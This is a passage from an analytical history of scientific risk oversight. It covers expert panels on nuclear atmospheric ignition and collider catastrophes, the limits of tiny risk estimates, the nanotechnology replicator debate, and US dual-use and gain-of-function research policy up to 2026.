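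Defenders can reply that study moved attention from imaginary replicators to a real hazard, the toxicity of nanoparticles. Attention did shift, and in Bosso's review, papers from about 2006 onwards emphasise uncertainty about the particles' effects and call for more safety research. Federal spending on the environmental, health and safety aspects of nanotechnology rose from $34.8 million in 2005 to $91.6 million in 2010, though that was still only about 5% of the total. Maynard (2008) describes some early results. Computer models at Oak Ridge National Laboratory suggested that buckyballs, hollow cages of carbon atoms, might deform DNA if they entered a cell's nucleus, and researchers in Dublin found that nanoparticles could change the structure of proteins. Maynard cautioned that much of this probably did not apply to many of the materials then in use.

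The social science centres did little to start this shift, since Colvin's testimony to Congress and Drexler's retreat from grey goo both came before the centres opened. Toxicologists could also test the nanoparticles in a sunscreen on cells or animals, whereas nobody had a replicator to test. The shift would probably have happened without the centres, though they may have helped it along.

Toxicologists also studied consequences without any power to stop research, and including them makes the reply stronger. Their findings gave critics much firmer grounds for argument than a novel did. But knowledge of the hazard did not lead quickly to new controls. At a hearing in October 2007, Representative Brian Baird said he was "genuinely puzzled" that the government had made so little progress on a plan for safety research. Nanomaterials went to market under statutes written decades earlier for ordinary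 chemicals, and Bosso expected no fundamental reform without a crisis.

The charge is too strong if it means that the programmes changed nothing, since some laboratories altered their habits and safety research grew, but it is fair about their effect on the overall course of development. The Congressional Research Service's *The National Nanotechnology Initiative* puts federal spending on nanotechnology at about $20.9 billion from 2001 to 2015. It is hard to find a large part of that research that was cancelled because of an assessment. That may be because nothing deserved cancelling, but the programmes had no power to refuse research, so there is no record of refusals from which to judge.

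### What remains in 2026

The Office of Technology Assessment still exists in law because Congress never repealed the act that created it, and U.S. Code's *Office of Technology Assessment* still listed its duties in January 2026. In 2019 the House voted $6 million to revive it, but the final budget left the money out. Some of its work has passed to the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress. That agency produced 16 technology assessments between 2002 and 2019, then set up a dedicated unit with 49 analysts and plans for 140. Like the old office, the unit belongs to Congress. Issues in Science and Technology's *Reinventing Technology Assessment* criticises the old office for never learning to include the informed views of ordinary people, and hiring expert analysts does not by itself correct that omission.

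The genome ethics programme continued after the Human Genome Project finished in 2003. The two nanotechnology centres did not become permanent, and NSF stopped supporting them after about a decade. Fisher has continued the laboratory studies at Arizona State University. The spending authorisations in the 2003 Act expired in 2008, and bills to renew the Act failed in three Congresses, but many of its other provisions have no expiry date.

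## Expert panels that judge whether a feared catastrophe is possible

Guston and Sarewitz believed that society could manage nanotechnology without deciding whether Joy's forecast of disaster was right. But a government or laboratory sometimes wants to know whether a feared event is physically possible or likely, so it appoints a feasibility panel, a temporary group of experts, to judge. Like an assessment programme, such a panel can't stop research. Its verdict can still strongly influence whether research goes ahead, because a laboratory has no reason to wait if its experts find that the catastrophe cannot happen.

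Some panels look for a physical bound that makes the event impossible, such as a shortage of energy. Others look for a natural precedent, meaning evidence that the same process has already occurred many times in nature without harm. Freitas's heat calculation gave a weaker physical bound, which limited how fast replicators could spread but did not rule them out.

### Igniting the atmosphere

The physicists who designed the atomic bomb wondered whether its heat might start nuclear reactions in the air that would spread around the world. Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* quotes Arthur Compton, who directed part of the project, as saying it would be better to accept Nazi slavery than to risk "drawing the final curtain on mankind". The project's theorists calculated that such a catastrophe could not happen. Three of them, Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin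 and Edward Teller, set out the argument in a report in 1946, the year after the first bombs exploded.

"Ignition of the Atmosphere with Nuclear Bombs" compares the energy that hot air would gain with the energy it would lose. Air is mostly nitrogen, and two nitrogen nuclei that collide hard enough can react and release energy. The reaction can spread only if the air gains energy this way faster than it loses it. Most of the loss comes from electrons, which give off radiation as they swerve past nuclei. This radiation escapes because air is transparent to it. Nobody had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei react with each other, so the paper assumes the worst case, that practically any two nuclei that touched would react.

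Even then, the losses exceeded the gains at every temperature. But the margin narrowed as the air got hotter, and the physicists found it disquieting that the losses were only about 1.6 times the gains a little above 100 billion degrees. They were also reassured by the amount of air involved. The reaction would have to start in a sphere of air about 57 metres in radius to keep enough of its own energy, and heating that much air to that temperature would take the complete fission of more than a thousand tonnes of material, while the Hiroshima bomb fissioned less than a kilogram. In a region that large, the escaping radiation would also collide with electrons and carry away still more energy.

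This is a good physical bound because it holds under assumptions much worse than anyone thought likely. It still depends on the analysis covering every way the reaction could spread. The paper acknowledged a "distant probability" that the reaction might spread in some more complicated way, and called for more work on the subject. Time reported that Hans Bethe, a leading theorist on the project, told a Senate committee that igniting the air or the sea seemed "extremely unlikely".

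None of this produced a probability, but one became attached to the episode. Kent (2003), in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, traces it to a magazine interview with Compton that the novelist Pearl Buck published in 1959. She reported that Compton said he would have refused to go ahead if the chance of catastrophe had been above three in a million, and that the calculated figure was slightly lower. In 2000 Kent, a physicist at Cambridge, asked Bethe about this. Bethe replied through an intermediary that Compton had made the number up "off the top of his head" and that it was "far, far too large". With about 2.3 billion people alive in 1945, a three-in-a-million chance of killing everyone equals roughly 7,000 expected deaths. Compton apparently thought that was about the most he could accept during a war. No one else was asked, and Kent found no sign that the magazine's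 readers objected.

### Strange matter on Long Island

In 1999 Brookhaven National Laboratory was preparing to start the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC), which smashes gold nuclei together. After press reports that the machine might destroy the Earth, the laboratory's director, John Marburger, asked four physicists to review the danger.

In *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC*, Jaffe, Busza and colleagues consider three disasters. They dismiss the idea that a collision might create a black hole because, even on a conservative measure, gravity in the collisions would be about 10²² times weaker than the force that holds nuclei together.

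Another possibility was that empty space is not in its most stable state. A violent enough collision might tip it into a different state, and the change would spread through the universe at the speed of light. Theory alone could not convincingly exclude this, so the reviewers looked for a precedent in cosmic rays, fast particles from space that have been colliding with one another and with other matter for billions of years. Piet Hut and Martin Rees had estimated in 1983 that about 10⁴⁷ comparable collisions had occurred in the part of the universe whose effects could have reached us. RHIC would produce about 2 × 10¹¹ in ten years. Dividing the second number by the first gives an upper limit of about 2 × 10⁻³⁶ on the chance that RHIC would trigger the change.

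The reviewers spent most of their effort on strangelets, hypothetical lumps of matter containing a type of quark that ordinary nuclei lack. A dangerous strangelet would convert each nucleus it met into more of itself until it had consumed the planet. For this to happen, strange matter would have to be stable in bulk, very small lumps would have to last long enough to matter, the lumps would have to be negatively charged so that they attracted nuclei, and the collider would have to be able to make them. The reviewers thought each of these unlikely.

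They also cited the Moon as evidence, because it has no atmosphere to protect it. Over five billion years, about 10²⁸ energetic iron nuclei from space have struck iron nuclei on its surface, and the Moon has not turned into strange matter.

The Moon's survival under cosmic rays is weaker evidence of RHIC's safety than it seems, because a cosmic ray hits a stationary target and whatever it creates keeps moving fast. According to *Problems with empirical bounds for strangelet production at RHIC*, a fast strangelet might break up as it slowed down inside the Moon. At RHIC two beams meet head on, so a strangelet could be created almost at rest and survive. Jaffe and colleagues accept that the Moon's survival is irrelevant under sufficiently pessimistic assumptions, but they consider those assumptions implausible and rely mainly on theory.

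They had been more confident in the first version of their review. Kent reports that it described an upper limit of roughly one in 10,000 on the chance of destroying the Earth as leaving "a comfortable margin of error". After he criticised this, they removed the reassurance, refined the calculation and added that they were not trying to decide what risk was acceptable. By then the government had authorised the experiments, and Kent understood that it had relied partly on the first version. He knew of no attempt to obtain a new authorisation.

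Kent also converted the limits into expected deaths. With six billion people alive, the weakest limit in the revised review, one in 100,000, allows for as many as 60,000. He stressed that the real risk could be far lower than the limit. But the public had heard that the limit was low enough by itself, and one in 100,000 is not low for a risk of killing everyone.

### Black holes at CERN

CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva, faced a similar question about its Large Hadron Collider (LHC). Ellis, Giudice and colleagues (2008), in *Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions*, work out the natural precedent as follows:

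1. A cosmic ray needs an energy of at least 10¹⁷ electronvolts to match an LHC collision when it hits a stationary proton.
2. About 5 × 10⁻¹⁴ such rays strike each square centimetre of the Earth every second. The Earth's surface is about 5 × 10¹⁸ square centimetres, so it receives around 250,000 a second.
3. In 4.5 billion years that adds up to more than 3 × 10²² collisions.
4. The LHC's two largest detectors each expected about 10¹⁷ collisions over the planned life of the experiments.

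Earth has naturally undergone the equivalent of about 100,000 LHC programmes. The Sun, which has 10,000 times the surface area, has undergone about a billion.

Most physicists expect a microscopic black hole to evaporate at once by giving off Hawking radiation, but nobody has observed this radiation. If the theory were wrong and such black holes lasted, a charged one made by a cosmic ray would stop inside the Earth. A neutral one could be moving fast enough to fly straight through, whereas one made at the LHC might be slow enough to stay. So the Earth's survival is not evidence that lasting neutral black holes made at the LHC would be harmless.

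The CERN reviewers relied on a paper by Steven Giddings and Michelangelo Mangano, who looked for objects dense enough to stop a fast, neutral black hole. White dwarfs, the compact remains of stars, are dense enough, but many have magnetic fields that weaken incoming cosmic rays too much for a fair comparison. In *The Black Hole Case*, the law professor Johnson (2009) writes that the argument depended on eight white dwarfs with the right mass, magnetic field and age.

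Johnson shows how the conclusion was stated with more certainty as it rose through CERN, although no new evidence had appeared. Giddings and Mangano found "no risk of any significance". Ellis and colleagues found "no conceivable danger". CERN's Scientific Policy Committee then wrote that the work excluded "any possibility" of danger.

The public saw these documents only after the committee had approved them. Rainer Plaga, a German astrophysicist, then argued that very small black holes might pass through white dwarfs without stopping, and suggested raising the collider's energy gradually. Giddings and Mangano replied within 19 days that he had applied a formula inconsistently and that his scenario seemed implausible. Johnson thinks they left some of Plaga's points unanswered. Plaga may well have been wrong, but this kind of challenge should have come before the verdict, while the reviewers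 could still easily change their conclusions.

### What a tiny probability is worth

Mangano spoke of probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰ at an Oxford conference, according to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017). In *Probing the Improbable*, Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008) explain why nobody should take such a figure at face value. An expert's calculation gives the chance of a catastrophe assuming the argument behind it is sound, but anyone deciding whether to go ahead needs the overall chance, which allows for a mistake in the argument.

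Let X be the catastrophe and A the statement that the argument is sound. Then

P(X) = P(X given A) × P(A) + P(X given not A) × P(not A)

Suppose a panel calculates a risk of one in a billion. If there is one chance in 1,000 that its argument is flawed, and one chance in 1,000 of catastrophe if it is, the second term is 0.001 × 0.001, or one in a million. The overall risk is then about a thousand times the panel's figure. It depends heavily on the two added numbers, as these examples show:

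| Chance that the argument is flawed | Chance of catastrophe if it is flawed | Overall risk when the panel calculates one in a billion |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 | about 1 in 1 million |
| 1 in 100 | 1 in 1,000 | about 1 in 100,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1 million | about 1 in 500 million |

If the panel had calculated a probability of 10⁻⁴⁰ instead of one in a billion, the first two results would hardly change. Beyond a certain point, a smaller calculated probability adds almost no assurance of safety, and only a more reliable argument would help.

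A flaw rate of one in 1,000 is not especially pessimistic. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that between one and ten in every 1,000 medical research papers would be retracted if all journals received as much scrutiny as the best ones. One analysis of strangelets at RHIC took about 30 steps, so even a one in 10,000 chance of error at each step gives a 0.3% chance that something is wrong. Scientists at Los Alamos, the laboratory that had worked on the atmosphere problem, also miscalculated badly in 1954, when they expected a hydrogen bomb test to yield between four and eight megatons. It yielded 15 because they had overlooked the contribution of one form of lithium, and the fallout killed a Japanese fisherman.

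The collider reviews also had a flaw, which no one noticed until Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed it out in 2005, when RHIC had been running for five years. People can only find themselves on a planet that has survived, so even if collisions often destroyed planets, everyone still alive would see a long record of safety. The Earth's survival is therefore weaker evidence than it seems. After correcting for this, Tegmark and Bostrom still found a risk below one in a trillion a year.

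Ord and colleagues applied their formula to the LHC. If people would accept 1,000 expected deaths out of 6.5 billion, the chance of destroying the Earth would have to be below about 1.5 in ten million. If the safety argument had a one in 10,000 chance of containing a serious error, the chance of disaster given such an error would have to be below 0.15% to stay within that limit. They thought such a low figure needed its own argument, which CERN had not supplied.

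This is the weakest part of their case, because a mistake in a safety argument does not make the disaster likely. Jaffe and colleagues made much the same point about strangelets. The loopholes that make the Moon irrelevant do not make dangerous strangelets easier to produce, and all four unlikely conditions would still have to hold. On that view, the chance of disaster given an error might be one in a million or much less, as in the last row of the table. Ord and colleagues are right that few people have any idea what number to use. The formula is therefore a good reason to distrust a figure like 10⁻⁴⁰, but a much weaker one for thinking that the LHC was too dangerous to switch on.

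Some readers objected that the formula would forbid everything, since nobody can prove that dropping a pencil won't end the world. The reply is that nobody knows of a way it could, so refusing to drop it is just as likely to be fatal. Price (2023), in *Big Bang, Low Bar*, would also ask whether the people raising the alarm have relevant expertise.

A panel can reduce the risk that its conclusion rests on a flawed argument by giving several independent ones. If two independent arguments each have a one in 1,000 chance of being flawed, the chance that both are flawed is one in a million. Giddings and Mangano came close to this. They argued that black holes should evaporate, that any that didn't should keep an electric charge and stop inside the Earth, and that if both claims were wrong, dense stars would show the damage. The same two people made all three arguments, so one mistake could still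 affect them all. The LHC has been colliding protons since 2009 without harm, as CERN predicted, but this would almost certainly also have happened if the risk had been one in a million.

### Reviewers who want the machine

According to Johnson, the Brookhaven review had four authors, three of whom planned to do experiments at RHIC and later did. The 2008 CERN review had five authors, four of whom worked in CERN's theory division. One of them, Mangano, helped to assess a danger on the basis of his own paper. Johnson says it would be a scandal if a drug company tried to sell a medicine on safety evidence like this.

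Physicists sometimes answer that they love their children and would hardly risk destroying the world. Johnson doesn't suspect them of wanting to, but he thinks they may tolerate a higher risk than other people would because they get more from the experiment. He cites the Brookhaven reviewers' comfort with their first limit. He also thinks a physicist with private doubts would gain little by speaking up, since the doubter would be ridiculed if nothing happened and would have very little time to benefit from being right if the Earth were destroyed.

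Johnson himself thought the odds of disaster were slim, and a panel probably needs some physicists, because outsiders cannot check a calculation about black holes in extra dimensions. Francesco Calogero, an Italian physicist, proposed that a "blue team" assess the danger as objectively as possible while a "red team" tries to prove that the experiment is dangerous. Kent wanted society to agree on an acceptable level of risk before the work began, and wanted experts with no stake in the experiment to take part. Both proposals separate the physics from the decision about how much danger is too much, and people outside a field can contribute to that kind of decision, as the residents of Cambridge, Massachusetts, had shown in 1977.

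When Johnson wrote, no judge had ruled on whether the LHC's safety case was good enough. CERN is immune from legal process in its host countries, and an American court dismissed a suit over the LHC for lack of jurisdiction.

### Prince Charles and the British inquiry

Panels that considered nanotechnology had a harder task. Bacteria copy themselves without consuming the whole biosphere, but nothing like Drexler's machine has ever existed in nature. No one knew enough about such machines to prove from physical law that they would fail.

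In January 2003 the ETC Group, a campaigning organisation based in Canada, published *The Big Down*, a long attack on nanotechnology. It discussed both runaway replicators and the possible toxicity of nanoparticles, and called on governments to halt commercial production of new nanomaterials. In April British newspapers reported that Prince Charles was alarmed, and "grey goo" appeared in headlines. In June the government asked the Royal Society, Britain's national academy of science, and the Royal Academy of Engineering to investigate.

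In July 2004 the prince wrote in the *Independent on Sunday* that he had never used the phrase "grey goo" and did not believe that tiny robots would devour the planet. He worried about more ordinary surprises, and mentioned thalidomide, the sedative that caused severe birth defects around 1960.

Fear of replicators probably helped prompt the inquiry, since the publicity came only weeks before it. The government was also in the middle of a bitter public argument about genetically modified crops and had good reason to avoid another. The fear explains much less about what the inquiry did, because the government asked the two academies about benefits, health, safety, ethics and regulation, and replicators were a small part of that.

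The academies published their report on 29 July 2004. They found no evidence that anyone would be able to build self-replicating machines in the foreseeable future, and advised regulators to concentrate on more immediate problems. Their finding was a judgement about the state of research in 2004, not an argument from physical limits or natural precedent, so it could go out of date.

The academies' advice on nanoparticles was much more specific. A substance that is harmless in larger pieces may behave differently as very fine particles, so they wanted regulators to treat the nanoparticle form of a chemical as a new substance. They also wanted factories and laboratories to treat manufactured nanoparticles as hazardous, and everyone to avoid releasing them into the environment as far as possible until more was known. They saw no case for a moratorium. The government accepted much of this advice,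 but in 2005 it declined to pay for the dedicated toxicity research centre they had recommended.

The inquiry handled the choice of judges better than the colliders' reviewers had. Its working group included a philosopher, an environmentalist and a consumer representative as well as scientists and engineers. Its task was also easier in one respect, because most members had little to lose if the group found that grey goo was possible.

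### Fat fingers and sticky fingers

The American argument over replicators was mostly between Drexler and Richard Smalley, a Rice University chemist who had shared a Nobel Prize for discovering buckyballs. In *Scientific American* in September 2001, Smalley tried to show that Drexler's assembler could never work. He argued that to control a chemical reaction, a machine has to control the atoms around the one it is placing as well. Each atom would need its own tiny arm, and since the arms are also made of atoms, they would not all fit. He called this the problem of fat fingers. He also argued that atoms would stick to the arms and could not be released, which he called the problem of sticky fingers. If Smalley was right, replicators of Drexler's type were physically impossible, and no safeguards against them were needed.

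Drexler replied that he had never proposed such fingers. Enzymes, and the ribosomes that make a cell's proteins, already bring molecules together precisely without an arm for every atom. *Chemical & Engineering News* published further letters between the two men on 1 December 2003, two days before President Bush signed the nanotechnology Act. Smalley accepted the example of enzymes but pointed out that they generally need water, so they can't make materials such as crystalline silicon or steel. Drexler answered that his machines would need neither enzymes nor water, because they would press reactive molecules together mechanically. Smalley said that pushing two molecules together would not make them react in the desired way, and accused Drexler of frightening children.

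Smalley's argument does not establish a physical limit. Ribosomes show that molecular machines can build things precisely, so his objection can only apply to particular materials and methods, and he did not calculate where the limit lies. But Drexler had not shown how to build the machines he described, and enzymes are poor evidence that a machine could work with diamond and without water. Neither man could point to a decisive experiment. Both also had a stake in the answer. Smalley had campaigned for federal nanotechnology funding, which talk of runaway robots might have endangered, and Drexler had spent more than 20 years on the idea.

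### What Congress asked and what it was told

Peterson had hoped that a panel would settle this dispute, but Congress asked the National Research Council only whether molecular self-assembly was feasible. The council's committee answered in *A Matter of Size* (2006), which is mostly a review of the federal nanotechnology programme.

The committee easily answered the literal question, because manufacturers already used self-assembly to make materials such as semi-permeable membranes and to help make simple devices such as sensors for medical tests. It added that simple self-assembly could not produce anything very complicated, because it has no way to correct errors. If each part has a one-in-a-million chance of joining wrongly, a structure with 1,000 parts comes out right 99.9% of the time, one with a million parts about 37% of the time, and one with ten million parts about once in 22,000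 attempts. Cells and factories avoid this problem by checking and sorting components along the way.

The committee then asked more broadly whether anyone could build complex systems with molecular precision, which was much closer to what Drexler and Smalley had been arguing about. The members found no fundamental barrier to shaping matter at the scale of single atoms. A team in Australia had already put individual phosphorus atoms at chosen places in a silicon crystal. If the smallest features that industry could make kept halving in size every five years, factories would reach the atomic scale in about 40 years. But such slow, difficult experiments were still very far from a machine that could make large objects cheaply.

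The committee neither endorsed nor rejected Drexler's calculations. It noted that they used accepted science but described tools that nobody could yet make. It concluded that nobody could reliably predict the error rates, speed and efficiency of such systems, and that the perfection and complexity of their products could not be "predicted with confidence". It compared the work to studies of the space elevator and to Konstantin Tsiolkovsky's 1903 paper on exploring space by rocket. A rocket put a satellite into orbit 54 years after Tsiolkovsky's paper, but nobody has built a space elevator.

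The committee's verdict on replicators was probably the most honest of any panel's, and the least useful to a legislator. It supported neither restricting replicators nor dismissing them as absurd. The committee recommended funding experiments to test the theory, which was sensible because the early steps, such as placing a few atoms, could not start a runaway process.

The chapter does not discuss whether a molecular manufacturing system could copy itself. Congress had asked about safeguards under the heading of responsible development, which the National Research Council covered in a separate chapter. Because feasibility was undecided, nobody could dismiss the need for safeguards on the grounds that replicators were impossible.

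## Reviewing research that could be misused

The organisers of Asilomar kept biological weapons off their agenda, and for the next 25 years American bodies overseeing biology worried mostly about accidents. In the autumn of 2001 somebody posted letters containing anthrax spores to journalists and politicians, killing five people and making 17 others ill. The FBI concluded that the sender was Bruce Ivins, an anthrax researcher at the army's laboratory at Fort Detrick, who killed himself in 2008 before he could stand trial. A National Research Council committee later found that the scientific evidence alone could not prove where the spores came from. If the FBI was right, the attacker was a specialist with permission to be in the laboratory, and physical containment would not have stopped him.

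Two experiments from about the same time raised a different worry, that published research could be misused. In 2001 Australian scientists trying to make a contraceptive virus for mice reported producing a strain of mousepox that killed even some vaccinated animals. The next year a team in New York State announced that it had built poliovirus from pieces of DNA ordered by mail. Neither team had broken a rule and nothing had escaped, but critics objected to the journals publishing the papers.

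This was a new kind of complaint for research oversight. In 2002 Congress tightened the law on who could keep dangerous pathogens, but that did not limit access to dangerous information in published papers. A committee that read proposals could not have caught the mousepox result either, because it surprised the researchers who got it. To catch unexpected results, reviewers would have to look again when the paper was ready.

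Since 1985, a US presidential directive had held that the government should either classify basic research or leave it unrestricted. In February 2003, a group of journal editors, including those of *Science* and *Nature*, offered a compromise. Although no law required it, they said they would sometimes ask for changes to a paper, or refuse to print it, if the likely harm outweighed the benefit.

### The Fink report's seven experiments

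The National Research Council had meanwhile asked a committee under Gerald Fink, a geneticist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, how to limit the misuse of biology without crippling it. The committee's report, *Biotechnology Research in an Age of Terrorism* (2004), named seven classes of experiment that deserved review and discussion before anyone did them or published the results. They were experiments that would:

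1. show how to make a vaccine ineffective;
2. give a pathogen resistance to useful antibiotics or antiviral drugs;
3. make a pathogen more harmful, or a harmless microbe harmful;
4. make a pathogen spread more easily;
5. change the range of species that a pathogen infects;
6. help a pathogen to escape diagnosis or detection;
7. make it possible to turn an organism or toxin into a weapon.

Both a weapon-maker and someone developing vaccines would want to know most of these things. A laboratory testing a new antibiotic, for instance, normally checks how readily bacteria become resistant to it, which seems to fall into the second class. The committee therefore wanted institutional biosafety committees to review the experiments on the list, with the RAC taking the difficult cases, and did not propose to ban any of them. It left decisions about publication to scientists and journals.

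The government took eight years to require anything like this review. It acted sooner on the committee's proposal for a national advisory board, which the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) set up in 2004.

### A board that could only advise

The National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB) first met in 2005. The HHS Secretary appointed up to 25 voting members from fields such as microbiology, public health, law, national security and scientific publishing. Officials from the relevant federal agencies sat with them but did not vote. The membership was broader than that of the RAC at its founding, when every member was a scientist.

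The board had even less power than the RAC. The government could ask it for general guidance or an opinion on a particular paper, but could ignore the answer. Researchers didn't have to send it anything. In 2005 officials asked it about papers on reconstructing the 1918 influenza virus, which had killed tens of millions of people, and the board supported publication. It never advised a journal to withhold anything in its first six years.

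### The influenza papers of 2011

In 2011 two NIH-funded teams, led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, submitted papers on H5N1 bird flu. The virus had killed about 60% of the people known to have caught it, though doctors may have missed milder cases. It rarely spread between people. Both teams had altered it to spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. They wanted to know whether the virus could gain this ability in nature.

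In December 2011 the board unanimously advised that *Science* and *Nature* publish the general findings without the details that would let someone repeat the work. The editors were willing to consider this if the government found a way to give the full papers to researchers who needed them, such as those watching for dangerous changes in wild viruses, but officials never produced a workable scheme.

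The advice also came only after the experiments were over, Fouchier had described his results at a conference in September, and reviewers and colleagues had read the manuscripts.

In January 2012 Fouchier, Kawaoka and 37 other flu researchers announced a voluntary 60-day pause on this kind of work, which they extended and which lasted a year. Like the signatories of the Berg letter, they included the people with the most to lose. But the flu researchers stopped after finishing their experiments, when they mainly risked losing permission to do more, whereas Berg's group had called for restraint before anyone did the experiments it feared.

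A World Health Organization meeting in February favoured publishing both papers in full after a delay. At the end of March the board reviewed revised versions and reversed itself, backing publication unanimously for Kawaoka's paper and by 12 votes to 6 for Fouchier's. By then Fouchier had made it clearer that his ferrets did not die when they caught the virus through the air. Members also heard that the findings could help people monitoring outbreaks, and knew that partial publication had proved impractical. Michael Osterholm, a board member, complained that officials had arranged a one-sided meeting to get this result.

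The Dutch government had more power over Fouchier's paper than the American board did. It told him he needed an export licence to send the manuscript abroad for publication, and he obtained one under protest. Both papers appeared in full by the end of June.

The affair probably changed policy more than the papers. On 29 March 2012, while the board was meeting, the US government issued its first policy on "dual use research of concern". Agencies had to check the research they funded on 15 dangerous agents and toxins for seven kinds of experiment, similar to those on Fink's list. A companion policy in 2014 required research institutions to do the same. From then on, the main review was supposed to happen early enough to redesign an experiment.

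### The funding suspension

The next intervention came from a fear of accidents. The Congressional Research Service (2025) attributes it partly to the continuing debate about flu research and partly to a series of mishaps in government laboratories unrelated to the two H5N1 studies. In the summer of 2014, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention admitted that dozens of its staff might have been exposed to live anthrax, and workers on the NIH campus found forgotten vials of smallpox in a storage room.

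In October 2014 the White House suspended funding for research expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful or more transmissible. The suspension at first affected 18 projects, 7 of which later received exemptions.

The two sides' estimates of the danger differed by a factor of more than three million. In 2014 the epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch and the biosecurity specialist Thomas Inglesby put the chance that a year of such work in one laboratory would start a pandemic at between one in 10,000 and one in 1,000. Fouchier calculated that, with his own laboratory's precautions, an infection there would spread to other people less than once in 33 billion years. Ord and colleagues' warning about the collider reviews applies to Fouchier's number, since the chance that he had overlooked something must be far greater than one in 33 billion.

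The suspension was meant to last until the government had a policy to replace it. According to the NSABB (2016) summary of its May meeting, the contractor Gryphon Scientific had analysed the risks and benefits, the board would make recommendations, and the White House would then write the policy. The board proposed extra oversight only for the few experiments that could produce a pathogen both highly transmissible and highly virulent in people.

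The White House issued guidance in January 2017, and HHS adopted a framework based on it that December, when the suspension ended. If a funding agency thought proposed research might create such a pathogen, it had to refer the proposal to an HHS panel. The panel asked, among other things, whether the pathogen was a credible source of a future pandemic, whether the benefits justified the risk, and whether a safer experiment could answer the same question.

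Since 2013, HHS had required a similar review for proposed research likely to make H5N1 spread through the air between mammals, and could refuse to fund it. The 2017 framework covered potential pandemic pathogens in general, but excluded most work on surveillance and vaccines. The panel reviewed only the projects that funding agencies sent it, which amounted to a handful over the following years.

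### Complaints about self-review

COVID-19 made the quality of these reviews a national political issue. Some politicians and scientists suspected that the virus had come from a laboratory in Wuhan, China, which had received NIH money through an American organisation. The origin of the virus is still disputed.

U.S. Right to Know's *NIH committee green-lighted Wuhan coronavirus experiments despite concerns, emails show* describes how a committee of NIH scientists handled a proposal for that laboratory in mid-2016, during the suspension. According to the article, members had doubts, relied on assumptions and did not look further. The group campaigns on the subject and gives the emails the least favourable interpretation. Even if that interpretation is right, the emails are evidence of how carefully NIH reviewed a grant, not of where the pandemic began.

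A more neutral source, the Government Accountability Office (GAO) audit *High Risk Research* (2026), supports part of the complaint. It found that HHS agencies do assess the risks of pathogen research and can refuse to fund it, but often don't tell the public what they concluded. In 2023 GAO had asked HHS to reveal more about who sat on its review panel and how it applied its criteria, but HHS had not done so by December 2025. Outsiders therefore couldn't tell a good review from a bad one, so it is as hard to defend the old system as to prove that it had failed.

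The biosecurity board, which HHS had reconvened in 2022, advised widening the rules. In May 2024 the White House combined the policies on dual-use research and on enhanced pandemic pathogens into one. Institutions spent a year preparing for the new policy to take effect on 6 May 2025 (Congressional Research Service, *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*, 2025). On 5 May President Trump signed Executive Order 14292, directing officials to revise or replace the policy within 120 days.

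The order also directed agencies to stop funding "dangerous gain-of-function research" in countries of concern and in countries with inadequate oversight, and to suspend it in the United States until the new policy was ready. Two days later, NIH stopped accepting applications for such research. In June, NIH's *Terminating or Suspending Dangerous Gain-of-Function Research* (2025) went further, applying even to collaborations in which no money was exchanged, as the University of Maine explained to its researchers.

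### What the 2026 policy forbids

The White House released the replacement on 28 July 2026, more than ten months late, though the document is dated 20 July. It prohibits federal funding for research on a biological agent if the research meets two conditions. The research must seek or achieve one of seven outcomes, or carry "a substantial risk" of achieving one, and it must be capable of causing "significant negative societal consequences".

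Five of the outcomes cover nearly everything on the Fink committee's list. The other two are making a population more susceptible to an agent and recreating an extinct or eradicated agent. Simon Wain-Hobson is a virologist who writes for Biosafety Now, a group that wants stricter control of such work. In *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research*, he welcomes the policy and connects it to the Fink list. On his reading, the government can no longer pay for experiments like Fouchier's and Kawaoka's, or for recreating the 1918 virus, work that the biosecurity board had supported publishing in 2005. The government now uses most of the Fink list to decide which experiments it will not fund, though the committee drew it up to decide which ones people should discuss before doing them.

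The earlier dual-use policies applied to a list of pathogens. The United States Government has dropped the list and defines a biological agent as almost any microbe or infectious material that can harm a person, an animal or a plant, or spoil food or equipment. So it is mainly the second condition that separates a pandemic virus from a mould. The policy's examples of serious consequences include a surge in hospital admissions that overwhelms the health system, and trade losses in an important farm product. They also include an "information hazard", which covers the fear from 2001 that a result could be dangerous simply because people know it.

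A second category, "potential" dangerous gain-of-function research, covers work that "could potentially result in" one of the outcomes. Agencies can fund it after review. The difference between the two categories may decide whether a laboratory gets any money, but the policy does not define how large a risk must be to count as "substantial". The policy is also inconsistent about the second category. A table lists such research as permissible after review, while the definition of the safety plan that researchers must submit states that it is not a plan for allowing potential dangerous gain-of-function research to take place. Presumably the plan is meant to change the experiment until it no longer falls in either category, but the policy does not state this.

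How the policy applies to the antibiotic test depends heavily on interpretation. The test is meant to show whether bacteria become resistant, so it appears to seek one of the outcomes. The second condition would probably exempt the test if it used an ordinary laboratory strain, but this is less clear for a bacterium that already puts many people in hospital. The policy does state that it doesn't prohibit developing essential medical products, and a footnote instructs reviewers to weigh the benefit of a future treatment against the harm.

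### The review route and the penalties

A proposal that might fall into the reviewable category goes through these steps:

1. The lead researcher decides whether the project meets either definition and attests to the answer in writing.
2. If it might, the researcher and a committee at the institution write an initial analysis of risks and benefits before applying for money. The committee needs at least five members with relevant expertise and no conflict of interest. The policy encourages institutions to include local residents and members of the existing biosafety committee, but does not require it.
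3. If an agency is considering funding the project, the two prepare a full assessment and a plan for changing the experiment or adding safeguards.
4. A single federal review body examines these papers and makes a recommendation, if practicable within 90 days. Emergencies and projects critical to national security can have a review within 30 days.
5. The agency decides. If it pays, the institution's committee checks the project at least once a year.

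A researcher whose work unexpectedly falls into the prohibited category must stop at once and tell the agency within 24 hours. The policy only suggests that journals consider stricter review for papers on such research, much as the editors had volunteered to do in 2003.

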